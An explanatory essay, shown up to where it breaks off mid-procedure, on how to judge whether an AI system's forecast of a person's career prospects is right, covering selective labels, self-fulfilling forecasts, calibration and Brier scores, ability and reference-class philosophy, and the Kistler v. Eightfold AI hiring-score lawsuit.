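# Judging whether an AI system is right about a person's prospects when the outcome is subjective or never observed

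## What a judgement of prospects is and why its answer can be missing

A judgement of prospects is a statement about what a person is able to do or how likely they are to succeed at something, such as a job, a degree, a company or a career. Teachers, recruiters and admissions committees make such judgements all the time. AI systems now make them too, both for the people being judged and for those who decide about them. Unlike weather forecasts, these judgements often can't be confirmed or refuted by what happens later.

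In an invented case, Mara, a second-year mathematics student, describes her marks and working habits to a chatbot and asks whether she could become a research mathematician. The chatbot answers that it is 90% sure she would not.

Waiting to see whether Mara becomes a research mathematician would take ten or fifteen years, and she has to pick her courses next month. The bigger problem is that neither outcome would settle whether the chatbot was right to give her a 10% chance. Things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so her success would not prove it wrong. If she doesn't become one, that would be the likelier result whether her real chance was 10% or 40%. Her career is only one data point, and there may not even be one, for three reasons that are easy to confuse.

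### Three gaps

People may not agree on what counts as success. At forty, Mara teaches at a small college and publishes a paper every three years. Her colleagues would disagree about whether she is a research mathematician, and no further fact about her life would settle the question.

The outcome may never be observed. Mara reads the answer and switches to economics, so nobody learns how she would have done in mathematics. Similarly, when an employer rejects an applicant, nobody learns how that person would have done in the job. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data that include outcomes only for people whom an earlier decision let through.

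The judgement may also change the outcome. Mara stays in mathematics, but the chatbot's 90% forecast leads her to skip the hard seminar where she would have met a supervisor, and no doctoral programme takes her. The forecast came true partly because the chatbot made it, so it was self-fulfilling.

How Mara's switch to economics bears on the chatbot's forecast depends on the wording. If the forecast was that she would not become a research mathematician, whether or not she tried, then her leaving makes it true, and the outcome counts as altered because the chatbot helped bring it about. If the forecast was that she would fail even if she tried, then her leaving is no evidence either way, and the outcome is missing because she never tried.

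The gaps also need different solutions. Defining success more precisely does not show how Mara would have done in the career she never started, and following every student for twenty years does not remove the effect of what the chatbot told them.

### The basic terms, on one year group

One invented example can illustrate the few terms needed to score such judgements. Mara is in a year group of 200 students, 6 of whom go on to become research mathematicians.

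The outcome is what happens to a student afterwards, whether or not anyone records it. The ground truth is whatever the people scoring a forecast accept as the right answer. The mathematics department might accept "holds a permanent research post within 12 years of the degree". It would then count a student who gets her post in year 13 as a failure, though she may be as good a mathematician as anyone who got one in year 12. Few departments track people for that long, so this one may settle for something it can check sooner, such as 3 published papers by the age of 30. That is a proxy outcome, a recorded measure that stands in for the success one cares about.

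The base rate is the share of the whole group that succeeds, here 6 in 200, or 3%. Mara's answer gave her a 90% chance of not making it, which means a 10% chance of making it. That is more than three times the base rate, so the answer puts her well ahead of her typical classmate, even though it sounded like a dismissal.

Now suppose that the chatbot gives 40 of the students, including Mara, a 10% chance and the other 160 a 1.25% chance. Of the 40, 4 succeed, and of the 160, 2 do. The chatbot is then calibrated, because the share of students who succeeded at each forecast level matches the chance it gave them. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. A chatbot that told all 200 students "3%" would also be perfectly calibrated for the group, and no student would learn anything about herself from it.

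The chatbot that says "3%" to everyone lacks discrimination, which in statistics means how well the scores rank people who succeed above people who fail. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). To calculate it, we pair each of the 6 successful students with each of the 194 others, which makes 1,164 pairs, and count how often the successful student had the higher figure. Mara's chatbot gave the successful student the higher figure in 632 pairs and gave both students the same figure in another 460. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is (632 + 230) / 1,164, or about 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The chatbot that says "3%" to everyone scores exactly 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

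All of these figures are probabilities, but people often want a yes or no. Someone has to pick a cutoff to turn a probability into that answer, and a sensible cutoff depends on how bad a wasted decade is compared with a missed calling, which is not a fact about anyone's talent. With a cutoff of 50%, the chatbot tells all 200 students "no". It is right about 194 of them, or 97%, even though it gives every student the same answer.

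The arithmetic works because the example supplies 200 outcomes, all under one definition, and assumes that the answers did not change any of them. In practice, such a record seldom exists for the people who get these judgements.

### Who gets such judgements now

Anyone can ask a general-purpose chatbot a question like Mara's. The reply is based on what the person chose to share, and it may be a number, a verdict or a few paragraphs of tactful prose. Unless Mara comes back years later to report how her career went, the company that runs the chatbot can't compare the answer with what happened.

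Applicant scoring is better documented. The Russian technology site CNews (2026), in *Нейросети вносят людей в «черные списки»* ("Neural networks are putting people on blacklists"), cites a World Economic Forum report according to which 90% of employers used some form of automation in hiring in 2025. That figure includes crude filters, such as one that rejects everyone without a degree, which need not predict anything about the individual. Kistler and Bhaumik's complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026) gives narrower estimates: nearly two-thirds of companies with more than 5,000 employees use AI to screen out candidates, and 38% use it to match and rank them. Those estimates come from a March 2023 *New York Times* article, so they are old for this industry.

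The score at the centre of the complaint is almost purely a judgement of prospects. Erin Kistler, a product manager with about 19 years' experience, and Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager with more than ten, filed the complaint in a California state court on 20 January 2026. Eightfold AI sells hiring software, and its customers include Microsoft, PayPal, Starbucks and Morgan Stanley, according to the plaintiffs. The two women want to represent everyone in the United States whom Eightfold's tools evaluated in a job application, within the time limits for suing. Neither got an interview for any job she applied for through the software. Bhaumik received an automated rejection for one Microsoft post two days after applying.

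The plaintiffs object to Eightfold's Match Score, a number from 0 to 5 in half steps that they allege ranks applicants by "likelihood of success". According to their account, which draws on Eightfold's own engineering posts, a language model first compares the applicant's past jobs and skills with the job description. The software then computes other features, including the job titles the applicant is likely to hold in future and how closely the applicant resembles high performers who have held the post. Finally, it combines these into one prediction, using tens of millions of past candidate-position pairs with known outcomes.

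What the score means depends on which outcome it predicts. The plaintiffs quote marketing material in which Eightfold gives interviews, offers and hires as examples. If those are the main outcomes, the score forecasts whom recruiters will pick, not who will do the job well. These outcomes are convenient because every applicant either got an interview or did not, so nobody's outcome is missing. But they are recruiters' decisions, and where recruiters read only the top of a list the software has sorted by score, the score influences the same decisions that are later used to confirm it. A proxy outcome of this kind fills the gap left by unobserved outcomes but widens the other two gaps.

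Kistler and Bhaumik argue that the score is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the federal law that governs credit files and background checks, and under a similar California statute. If they are right, Eightfold had to ensure that applicants knew of the report and could review and correct it. The plaintiffs do not ask the court to find that the score was wrong about them. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, notes in *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) that this theory does not depend on proving that the algorithm is biased. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, applicants accuse another vendor of discrimination by race, age and disability.

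The two sides also disagree about what data the software uses. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and device activity. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the software uses data that candidates intentionally share or customers provide, that Eightfold does not scrape social media, and that the allegations are "without merit". The plaintiffs cite Eightfold's privacy policy as evidence that the platform takes in professional data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow.

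Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for the Northern District of California and, in April 2026, asked the court to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, had issued guidance in 2024 that the act does cover algorithmic employment scores, but the Trump administration rescinded it the following year. Briefing on the motion ended on 9 July. Accounts of what happened next conflict. Epstein Becker Green report oral argument before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers on 4 August, while Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* says the court cancelled the August hearing and chose to decide the motion from the written filings. Neither account reports a ruling, and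 the court has made no findings on the allegations.

If the plaintiffs eventually win, a rejected applicant could show that an input was wrong, such as a degree missing from her profile or an employer she never worked for, but not that the forecast was wrong, because nobody saw her do the job. The act requires reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", but it is hard to say what accuracy means for a score of 2.5 out of 5 that helped keep someone from getting the job.

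Another employer could supply part of the missing evidence by hiring her. Ifeoma Ajunwa, an Emory University law professor quoted by CNews, thinks this is less likely when many companies use the same system, because she believes the system stores a rejection and repeats it, like a blacklist. Kistler and Bhaumik make a weaker claim, that Eightfold keeps an applicant's data and can use them when the same person applies elsewhere. If Ajunwa is right, a shared tool removes the independent second opinions that might have exposed a bad forecast.

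Before anyone can score the chatbot's answer to Mara, they have to settle what would count as success and what "could" implies about her ability, and then what "90% sure" means when it is about one person. Recorded outcomes come next, because they show how well models predict in the most favourable conditions. Rejected applicants and people who gave up are a harder case, and judgements that help to bring about their own outcome are harder still. The remedies come after these problems because the problems determine what the remedies have to achieve. Researchers can tie predictions to a stated action, vary advice at random and, where no outcome will ever arrive, check a system's answers against one another. The last question is how far all this would justify calling the chatbot's answer to Mara correct.

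## What "success" and "ability" would have to mean for the judgement to be true

Mara asked whether she *could* become a research mathematician, and the chatbot answered that she *would* not. These are different claims. If Mara has the talent but prefers economics, she could become a mathematician and still won't. A judgement about someone's prospects can mean at least four things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

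| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated event | Mara will hold a permanent research post by 2040 | University staff lists in 2040 |
| Ability | Mara can do original research | What she would do under stated conditions, which may never arise |
| Fit or happiness | Mara would be happy as a mathematician | Her own reports, once someone has decided which of them count |
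| Verdict | Mara is not cut out for mathematics | Nothing, until the speaker explains what it implies |

Forecasts of dated events are the easiest to judge. People can disagree about whether a post in a company laboratory counts, but once they agree on a definition, anyone can check the staff lists. The chatbot's answer to Mara is almost this kind of forecast, but it has no date. She would prove it wrong by getting a post, but if she still has none at 45, nobody can yet say the forecast came true, because she still might get one.

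### Abilities that nobody sees

"Mara can do original research" may be true even if she becomes an economist and never proves a theorem. Vetter and Jaster (2017) point out in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that people keep their abilities while they aren't using them; a swimmer on dry land can still swim. So a missing outcome doesn't make an ability claim meaningless. The claim is about what Mara would do in circumstances that may never come about, and philosophers have had great difficulty specifying those circumstances.

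The obvious proposal about ability, which goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore in 1912, is almost uncontroversially false, according to Vetter and Jaster. On this proposal, a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, last revised 2025) gives a counterexample in each direction. In the first, a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. She surely has the ability to sink it, but it is false that she would sink it if she tried, since she did try. In the second, which comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, someone has such a horror of small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood, that he can't touch one. Yet it may well be true that he would take one if he chose to, because he would only choose to if the horror were gone.

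Both cases have counterparts in careers. One abandoned doctorate, like one missed putt, does not show that the person lacked the ability. And if a student is so convinced of her own stupidity that she can't open the textbook, it may be true that she would succeed if she tried, but false that she is able to.

The philosopher Romy Jaster replaces the single "would" with a proportion. According to Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough share of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. The golfer passes, since she sinks most such putts. The man with the sweets fails, because there is no relevant situation in which he forms the intention. How high a share is high enough depends on the context, and so does the importance of succeeding often as against succeeding brilliantly. Jaster combines the two in a toy formula:

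success rate = (m × reliability) + (n × achievement)

Here m and n are weights that reflect what matters in the context, and achievement can stand for a person's best, worst or average performance. Suppose Mara would solve 60% of the research problems she took on, but her best result would rate 0.2 on a scale where 1 is ideal. Her classmate Tom would solve 15%, with a best result of 0.9. If both weights are 1, Tom scores higher, 1.05 to 0.80. If reliability counts three times as much as achievement, Mara scores higher, 2.00 to 1.35. Nobody could measure these quantities across situations that never happen, and Jaster doesn't suggest that people calculate them. But the example shows that two professors could agree about everything Mara and Tom would do and still disagree about who has more mathematical ability.

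Having an ability can also require very little reliability. Vetter and Jaster's example is Usain Bolt, who had the ability to run 100 metres in world-record time although he almost always fell short when he tried. They add that an artist may produce something innovative only once or twice in a lifetime, and perhaps over lunch instead of while trying. Research seems closer to this than to putting. But the philosopher Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player, who hits the bullseye once in his life, does not have the ability to hit it. The difference is presumably how easily luck alone could have produced the result, since beginners do hit bullseyes by chance but nobody proves a hard theorem that way. So for an ability like Mara's, one success can be strong evidence that she has it, while one failure is weak evidence that she lacks it. This makes a forecast of failure much harder to confirm than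 to refute.

Choosing the conditions is the main difficulty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane's bicycle has been stolen. She can ride her bike in the sense that she has the balance and the legs for it, but she can't ride it this afternoon. On the view that the philosopher David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed, both statements are correct, because speakers hold different facts fixed when they say "can".

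Like almost all second-year students, Mara can't do original research now, so the claim has to be about what she could do after years of training, and it has to specify that training. Suppose she works twenty hours a week in a shop and nobody in her department works in number theory, the field she likes. Under those conditions, her chance of producing publishable work might be 10%. With a funded doctoral place and a supervisor in number theory, it might be 40%. If a chatbot gives her one figure without naming the conditions, it has left out what determines whether the figure is right.

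When a claim about a person's ability states the conditions, the ability it describes doesn't depend on the speaker's interests. "Given a funded place, a supervisor in her field and five years of full-time work, Mara would produce a publishable result" means the same thing whoever says it. This answers some philosophers' objection that a person's abilities can't depend on a speaker's interests. The claim is also a prediction about what would happen if she tried, which researchers could test on students like her.

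### Recorded measures and the quality behind them

Nobody can observe what Mara would do in a life she doesn't lead, so anyone scoring a judgement of her ability has to use something on record. Psychologists met this problem early with intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly either. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the standard treatment in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They called a quality a "construct" if people postulate it to explain behaviour and no single measurement defines it. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the quality it is said to measure.

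Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking a test against a theory of the quality it is meant to measure when there is no true value to compare it with. The theory links the quality to things people can observe, and the test gains support when the data show those links. A measure of research ability, for example, ought to rise with training, agree with the opinions of supervisors who haven't seen it, and predict who solves problems that are new to everyone. It shouldn't mainly follow parents' income. If one of these predictions fails, the measure may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the researchers may have run a poor study, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

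Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this reasoning to algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). A developer who chooses which column of a dataset to predict has made a claim about measurement, even if she thinks of the choice as a technical detail. Jacobs and Wallach treat teacher effectiveness, an offender's risk of reoffending, and fairness itself as constructs in this sense. They also count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity. If a mathematics department began to reward paper counts, its students would have a reason to split one good paper into three, and the count would become a worse measure of ability.

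*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) looks at systems that help people make decisions, and separates the target, which is what the decision-maker cares about, from the proxy, which is the recorded data used in its place. In hiring, the target might be job performance and the proxy a supervisor's reviews. The paper divides building such a system into two steps. Developers first decide how the recorded data will represent the target, which is the measurement step, and then train a model to predict the resulting proxy, which is the prediction step. They can check the prediction step by measuring accuracy or AUC on held-out cases, but this doesn't check the measurement step, because the data never contain the target.

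A high AUC is therefore evidence only that the system predicts the proxy well. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed published methods for combining human and machine judgement and found five that assume the proxy and the target are the same. They also cite cases where the difference between the two caused harm, including teachers fired without good reason.

As one check, they recommend training a model on one proxy and testing it on others. A model that learned to predict three papers by the age of 30 should also predict permanent posts and the opinions of other mathematicians reasonably well. If it doesn't, the paper count probably reflects something the other proxies don't. Passing this check is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because all these proxies may favour students from famous departments.

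Guerdan and colleagues also describe the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues proposed for child welfare. The test is to suppose that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what concerns would remain. A model that perfectly predicted "three papers by the age of 30" would still give a low score to a student who spends eight years on one important problem. The test would also expose the weakness of many success labels, including the one in VCBench, a benchmark for predicting which start-up founders succeed.

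### Noise in the proxy

A proxy can fall short because it is noisy or because it measures the wrong thing, and statistics helps with the noise. Suppose a hiring score has a correlation of 0.30 with supervisors' ratings of the people hired, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Supervisors rate people inconsistently, which may be part of the reason the correlation is not higher.

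The usual correction treats each rating as the employee's real performance plus random noise. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real performance. Noise unrelated to the hiring score adds variance to the ratings without changing their covariance with the score, so it lowers the correlation. The observed correlation equals the correlation with real performance multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so the correction divides the observed correlation by that square root. With an observed correlation of 0.30 and a reliability of 0.52, the corrected correlation is 0.30/√0.52, or about 0.42.

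The figure of 0.52 comes from Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), who pooled studies in which two supervisors rated the same employee. It is the average correlation between the two supervisors' overall ratings. If both supervisors see the same performance and each adds separate noise, that correlation equals the reliability.

Murphy and DeShon (2000) rejected this assumption. Two supervisors may disagree because one watches the employee with clients and the other reads her reports, so each knows something the other doesn't. Counting all such disagreement as noise makes the reliability too low and the corrected correlation too high. The corrected correlation would be 0.37 at a reliability of 0.65, but only 0.34 at 0.80. Defenders of the lower reliability answer that employers want to measure performance in a way that doesn't depend on who rates it, so one supervisor's slant counts as error.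 More data on how often supervisors agree can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the ratings are supposed to measure.

Even with the right reliability, the correction can't fix ratings that measure the wrong thing. If all supervisors favour cheerful people who stay late, that shared bias makes their ratings agree more, and the formula counts it as part of real performance. The corrected 0.42 would then partly reflect how well the hiring score predicts cheerfulness. Two librarians who count Mara's papers will agree every time, so the reliability is 1 and there is nothing to correct, but that doesn't show whether paper counts measure research ability. The correction also doesn't help any applicant, because it raises the estimate of the score's quality without changing how the score ranks them.

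### Whose report of happiness, and when

No staff list can show whether Mara would be happy as a mathematician. What she says about it is the best evidence available, but it will change. At 26, after a year stuck on one problem, she may say the career was a mistake, and at 40 she may be glad of it. If someone asks her at 65, she will answer from memory, and people remember poorly how they felt. Anyone who scores a forecast of happiness must decide whether to use reports from the time or from later, and which years to include. The forecaster ought to decide this in advance, because almost any forecast will match what she says in some year.

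The philosopher L. A. Paul sees a deeper obstacle. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that people can't know the value of some experiences until they have had them. The paper *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* reduces the core of her argument to two premises:

1. You can know what it is like to do something only if you have done it.
2. You can work out, even approximately, how much you would value what it is like only if you know what it is like.

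So you can't work out that value beforehand, which means you can't choose as standard decision theory recommends, by weighing how good each outcome would be against how likely it is. Durian, a fruit with a notorious smell, is a small example. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's account of Paul's view, other people's descriptions of durian don't capture the experience or how you will value it. Parenthood, her main example, adds a second problem, because having a child also changes what the parent cares about, so the values they hold when choosing differ from the ones they hold afterwards.

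A research career plausibly has something of both. Mara's exercises have known answers and take an evening, while a research problem can take two years and turn out to rest on a false conjecture. A decade among mathematicians would also change her idea of a good life. If Paul is right, Mara can't learn how much she would value the career from a chatbot's description, however accurate. But Paul's argument concerns only what Mara can know in advance, so there could still be a fact about whether she would be happy.

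*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) presents evidence against Paul's second premise. Gilbert suspected that people would predict their feelings about a future experience better if they asked someone who had already had it instead of imagining it.

In the first experiment, each female student went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, she predicted how much she would enjoy it. Some women had only the man's photograph and his own profile of himself. Others had only a report of how much one other woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman then saw the information she had missed, so they all went into the date knowing the same things. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, the stranger's report halved the gap between predicted and actual enjoyment. The sample was very small.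 The abstract gives 25 women and press accounts give 33, perhaps because the abstract leaves out the first woman to meet each man, who only supplied a report.

In the second experiment, which was about an unpleasant event, 88 students wrote a story and were told that someone would use it to assign them one of three personality types. Half read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each. The other half learned only how one other student had felt on receiving the least flattering type. Everybody then received that type. The students who had relied on another student's reaction made prediction errors 63% smaller than those of the first half.

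After their dates, 75% of the women thought that the profile and photograph would have given them the better forecast, and 84% expected to do better with a profile next time. In Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert attributes this to people's mistaken belief "that everyone is remarkably different from everyone else".

These results show that people can estimate how they will feel without knowing much about what the experience will be like, which Paul's second premise rules out. But her defenders can fairly reply that the students had been on dates and heard criticism before, so neither event was new to them in the way that parenthood is, and neither changed what they valued. The first experiment is also flawed because every woman had read the other woman's report by the time of her date. The report may have influenced how much she enjoyed the date, which would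 make a forecast that repeated the report look more accurate than it was.

In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), Gilbert predicts that two random people who ranked all human experiences from best to worst would agree almost completely, which is why strangers' reports are useful. But he accepts that these reports are a poor guide where reactions vary widely, as with a favourite number. Ten years of pure mathematics would delight a few people and make most miserable, so a random stranger's report would be of little use to Mara. She needs reports from people who resembled her at twenty, including some who took the same path and left it.

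A chatbot could pass on such reports if someone had collected them. Others could check a claim such as "Of 50 people with marks and interests like yours who began a doctorate, 30 say they would do it again." Mara wouldn't learn from it what the life is like, but it might still be the most useful thing anyone could tell her about it.

### Whether there is anything to be right about

One response to these difficulties is to score only the stated proxy. The department settles on "a permanent research post within 12 years", counts who got one, and refuses to discuss what the proxy stands for. Anyone who does the count gets the same answer, and nobody can change the definition after the result is in. This is a sound policy provided that the person who receives the judgement hears about the proxy too. The department has scored what the chatbot told Mara if it gave her a 10% chance of a permanent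 post within 12 years, but not if it told her that she will fail as a mathematician. The plaintiffs' account of Eightfold's Match Score suggests the same mismatch.

Others hold that the quality is real and that every measure of it is imperfect. This fits how people behave. When the department learns about the excellent student who got her post in year 13, it wants to change its rule, which makes sense only if the rule was a proxy for something else. If marks, supervisors' opinions and later theorems all put students in roughly the same order, a shared underlying ability is a reasonable explanation. But "imperfectly measured" can excuse any mistake. Suppose Mara gets her post, and someone who doubted her replies that a post is a poor sign of the ability she still lacks. Unless he said beforehand what would change his mind, no evidence can count against his claim. He may also be wrong that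 there is one ability to measure, since finding good problems, solving them and explaining the solutions may be unrelated talents.

On the most sceptical view, no fact makes a pure verdict true or false. Two professors might agree on every forecast about Mara, including her chance of a post, the papers she would write and how she would feel from day to day. One might still conclude that she isn't cut out for mathematics while the other tells her to go ahead. Nothing that happens to Mara could show which of them is right, because they disagree about what makes a career worth attempting.

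That seems correct about these two professors, but few real verdicts make no prediction at all. Most people who tell a student that she isn't cut out for mathematics would take it back if she won a major prize, so they must have been predicting something. It makes sense to ask them what else would change their minds. If they name a post, a result or a level of performance under certain conditions, they have made a claim that someone can try to score. If nothing Mara did could change their minds, they are giving her advice, and she can reject it without being mistaken about any fact.

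## What "90% sure" means about one person

Suppose none of the three gaps applies to Mara. She and the chatbot both define success as a permanent research post within 12 years of her degree. She stays in mathematics, the forecast doesn't affect how she works, and somebody looks up the result when the 12 years are over. Even then, the result is weak evidence about whether 90% was the right figure.

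### Scoring one forecast

The usual way to score a probability comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that people had argued for more than half a century about how to grade weather forecasts, partly because they couldn't agree on a scale. The score that now carries his name is, in its common form, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

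Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The chatbot gave Mara a 10% chance of success, so it scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if she fails and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if she succeeds.

Suppose Mara's tutor gave her a 40% chance of succeeding. He scores 0.16 if she fails and 0.36 if she succeeds. If she fails, the chatbot scores better than the tutor, but anyone who gave her no chance gets a perfect 0, which is better than both. Whatever her real chance was, a single failure gives the best score to whoever gave her the lowest chance.

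The score becomes informative as an average. If the real chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. Stating the real chance therefore gives the best expected score, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule as long as the forecast doesn't change the outcome. If Mara's real chance is 40%, the tutor's expected score is 0.24 and the chatbot's is 0.33. But there is a 60% chance that she fails, and if she does, the chatbot gets the better score even though the tutor was exactly right.

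Averages can also mislead when success is rare. In Mara's year group of 200, the chatbot gave 40 students a 10% chance and the rest 1.25%, for an average Brier score of 0.0279. Giving everyone the base rate of 3% scores 0.0291, and giving everyone 0% scores 0.0300. All three scores look excellent on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, so a Brier score means little unless you compare it with the score for the base rate.

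### How many results it takes

To test the chatbot's 90% forecast, somebody has to collect the results of many students who received it. Suppose a sceptic thinks 80% of such students fail, not 90%. A standard calculation gives the number of results needed to tell these two rates apart.

If the true failure rate is 90%, the share who fail in a group of n students varies around 0.9 with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/n), or 0.3/√n. A test at the 5% significance level rejects the 90% claim when the observed share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0.9, which happens 5% of the time when the claim is true. The lower cutoff is therefore 0.9 − 0.588/√n.

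If the true rate is 80%, the standard deviation is 0.4/√n. The sceptic wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the test rejects the claim when he is right. For that, the cutoff has to lie 0.84 standard deviations above 0.8, at 0.8 + 0.337/√n. The two expressions for the cutoff are equal when

√n = (0.588 + 0.337)/0.1 = 9.25, so n ≈ 85.5

He therefore needs about 86 students. If the chatbot's figure is right, he can expect about 77 of them to fail, and the test rejects the figure if 71 or fewer do.

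In Mara's department, 40 students a year get this forecast, so the test requires three successive year groups, and the last results arrive 14 years after the first group graduates. Telling 90% from 85% takes about 316 students, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Even if the forecast passes the test with 86 students, the true rate could easily be 88% or 93%.

### Which people count as similar

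The test also requires someone to decide which students are similar to Mara. Weather forecasters have the same difficulty. When they give a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day 3 times out of 10. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a survey of pedestrians in five cities, in which several people in New York and Berlin thought it meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. The official meaning is clearer, but it depends on which conditions count as "like today's".

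A nearer and more likely outcome for Mara is getting a doctoral place if she applies. Among past applicants with top marks like hers, 70% got a place. Among past applicants who, like her, worked at least twenty hours a week in a job, 20% did. Mara belongs to both groups, and both percentages are correct. This is the reference class problem: a person belongs to many groups with different success rates, and the data don't show which rate applies to that person.

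It is better to look at applicants with both top marks and long hours when there are enough of them. But Mara also wants to do number theory, comes from a small town and started university a year late. If each such fact is true of half of all students, and the facts are unrelated, matching on seven such facts cuts 10,000 records to about 78. That is fewer than the 86 needed to tell 90% from 80%, and matching on a few more leaves only Mara.

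The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors estimated she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman". Dawid traces the figure to a genetics company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes. He asks whether she or her doctor was right to treat this group figure as her own risk.

More data about the same person don't necessarily help. In another of Dawid's examples, Karl, a student, is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. These will usually differ, because the first doesn't account for how hard the statistics exam is and the second doesn't account for how good Karl is.

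Even if Karl could retake the exam indefinitely, his long-run failure rate might not show his chance of failing the first time, because each failure could hurt his confidence and each pass could improve it. Dawid compares this to an urn that starts with one red ball and one green ball, where each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red first is 50%, but the long-run share of red draws can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on early luck. Research careers may work similarly, because an early result brings funding and confidence, which make the next result more likely. If so, even a long record of someone's successes would be a poor guide to the chance she had at the start.

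### Whether Mara has a probability of her own

Some people define probability as a share of a long series of cases. On that view, a group of applicants has a success rate, but Mara, who applies once, has no probability of her own. Others think she has a real tendency to succeed, as arsenic has a tendency to kill. Dawid objects that nobody has explained how to measure such a tendency except by going back to groups. Still others define probability as the odds at which someone would bet. The 90% then describes the bettor's uncertainty, and two people with different information can reasonably give different figures.

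Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem affects all of these views, though philosophers used to regard it as a defect of the first alone. Someone who believes in tendencies has to say which features of Mara's situation produce her tendency, and a bettor has to decide which evidence should set the odds. A view can avoid the problem by allowing any odds that are consistent with one another, but then it gives Mara no reason to rely on the number.

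Hájek proposes that every probability is conditional. On this view, Mara has no unconditional chance of a place, only a chance given her marks, given her working hours, or given both. The 70% and the 20% then no longer conflict, but she still has to decide which one to act on, and Hájek accepts that this problem remains. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that calling the number a degree of belief does not solve the problem either, because we still have to work out which facts should constrain the belief.

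Dawid rejects objective individual risks more bluntly, writing in a footnote that "there are no such things!" He would still give the odds at which he would bet on one person's outcome after considering everything he knew about that person and about others. In his view, other people should care about his odds only if his earlier forecasts have matched the results in many suitably chosen groups. He adds that a forecast using more detail can be sharper but is harder to check, so it may be worth deliberately using only a few simple characteristics.

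No record of outcomes could refute Dawid on this point. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) imagine two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose at random, in advance, which days would certainly be wet and which would certainly be dry. The weather records would look the same in both. In the same way, if 9 out of 10 students like Mara fail, each may have had a 10% chance of succeeding, or one in ten may have been certain to succeed and the rest certain to fail.

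A margin of error doesn't fix the problem with an individual figure either. Some psychologists have tried to calculate one for single people. In their example, a player wins if a card from a shuffled pack is not a diamond, so his chance is 75%. For a single deal, they give a margin from 12% to 99%. Dawid replies that this misapplies the formula, because the 75% is not in doubt and a single deal can only be won or lost. If a chatbot tells Mara "90%, give or take 5", the 5 can describe uncertainty about the failure rate in some group, but not how far her own result might fall from 90%.

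If Hájek and Dawid are right, the chatbot's figure is a claim about people who share certain facts with Mara, not a measurement of something inside her. The chatbot hasn't specified which facts.

### Two good models that disagree about her

The reference class problem also appears when two models have equally good records. Suppose one predicts doctoral places from marks alone and the other from working hours alone. A university tests both on 400 past applicants whose results neither model has seen.

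| Applicants | Number | Got a place | Marks model | Hours model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top marks, long hours (Mara's group) | 50 | 20 (40%) | 70% | 20% |
| Top marks, short hours | 150 | 120 (80%) | 70% | 70% |
| Lower marks, long hours | 150 | 20 (13%) | 20% | 20% |
| Lower marks, short hours | 50 | 20 (40%) | 20% | 70% |

Two models each give 200 of the same 400 applicants a 70% chance of getting a place, and 140 of those 200 get one. Each gives the other 200 a 20% chance, and 40 of them get a place. Both models are perfectly calibrated on these applicants, and both have an average Brier score of 0.185. One model gives Mara a 70% chance and the other gives her 20%, and their overall records provide no basis for preferring either estimate.

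Roth and colleagues show how to use the disagreement itself as a test. If the models' average forecasts for a group are 70% and 20%, the group's actual success rate can't be close to both, so at least one model is wrong about that group by 25 points or more. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Choose how large a difference matters, say 5 points, and what share of people may still have such a difference at the end, say 5%.
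2. Find everyone for whom the models differ by more than that. Separate the people to whom the first model gives the higher figure from those to whom the second does.
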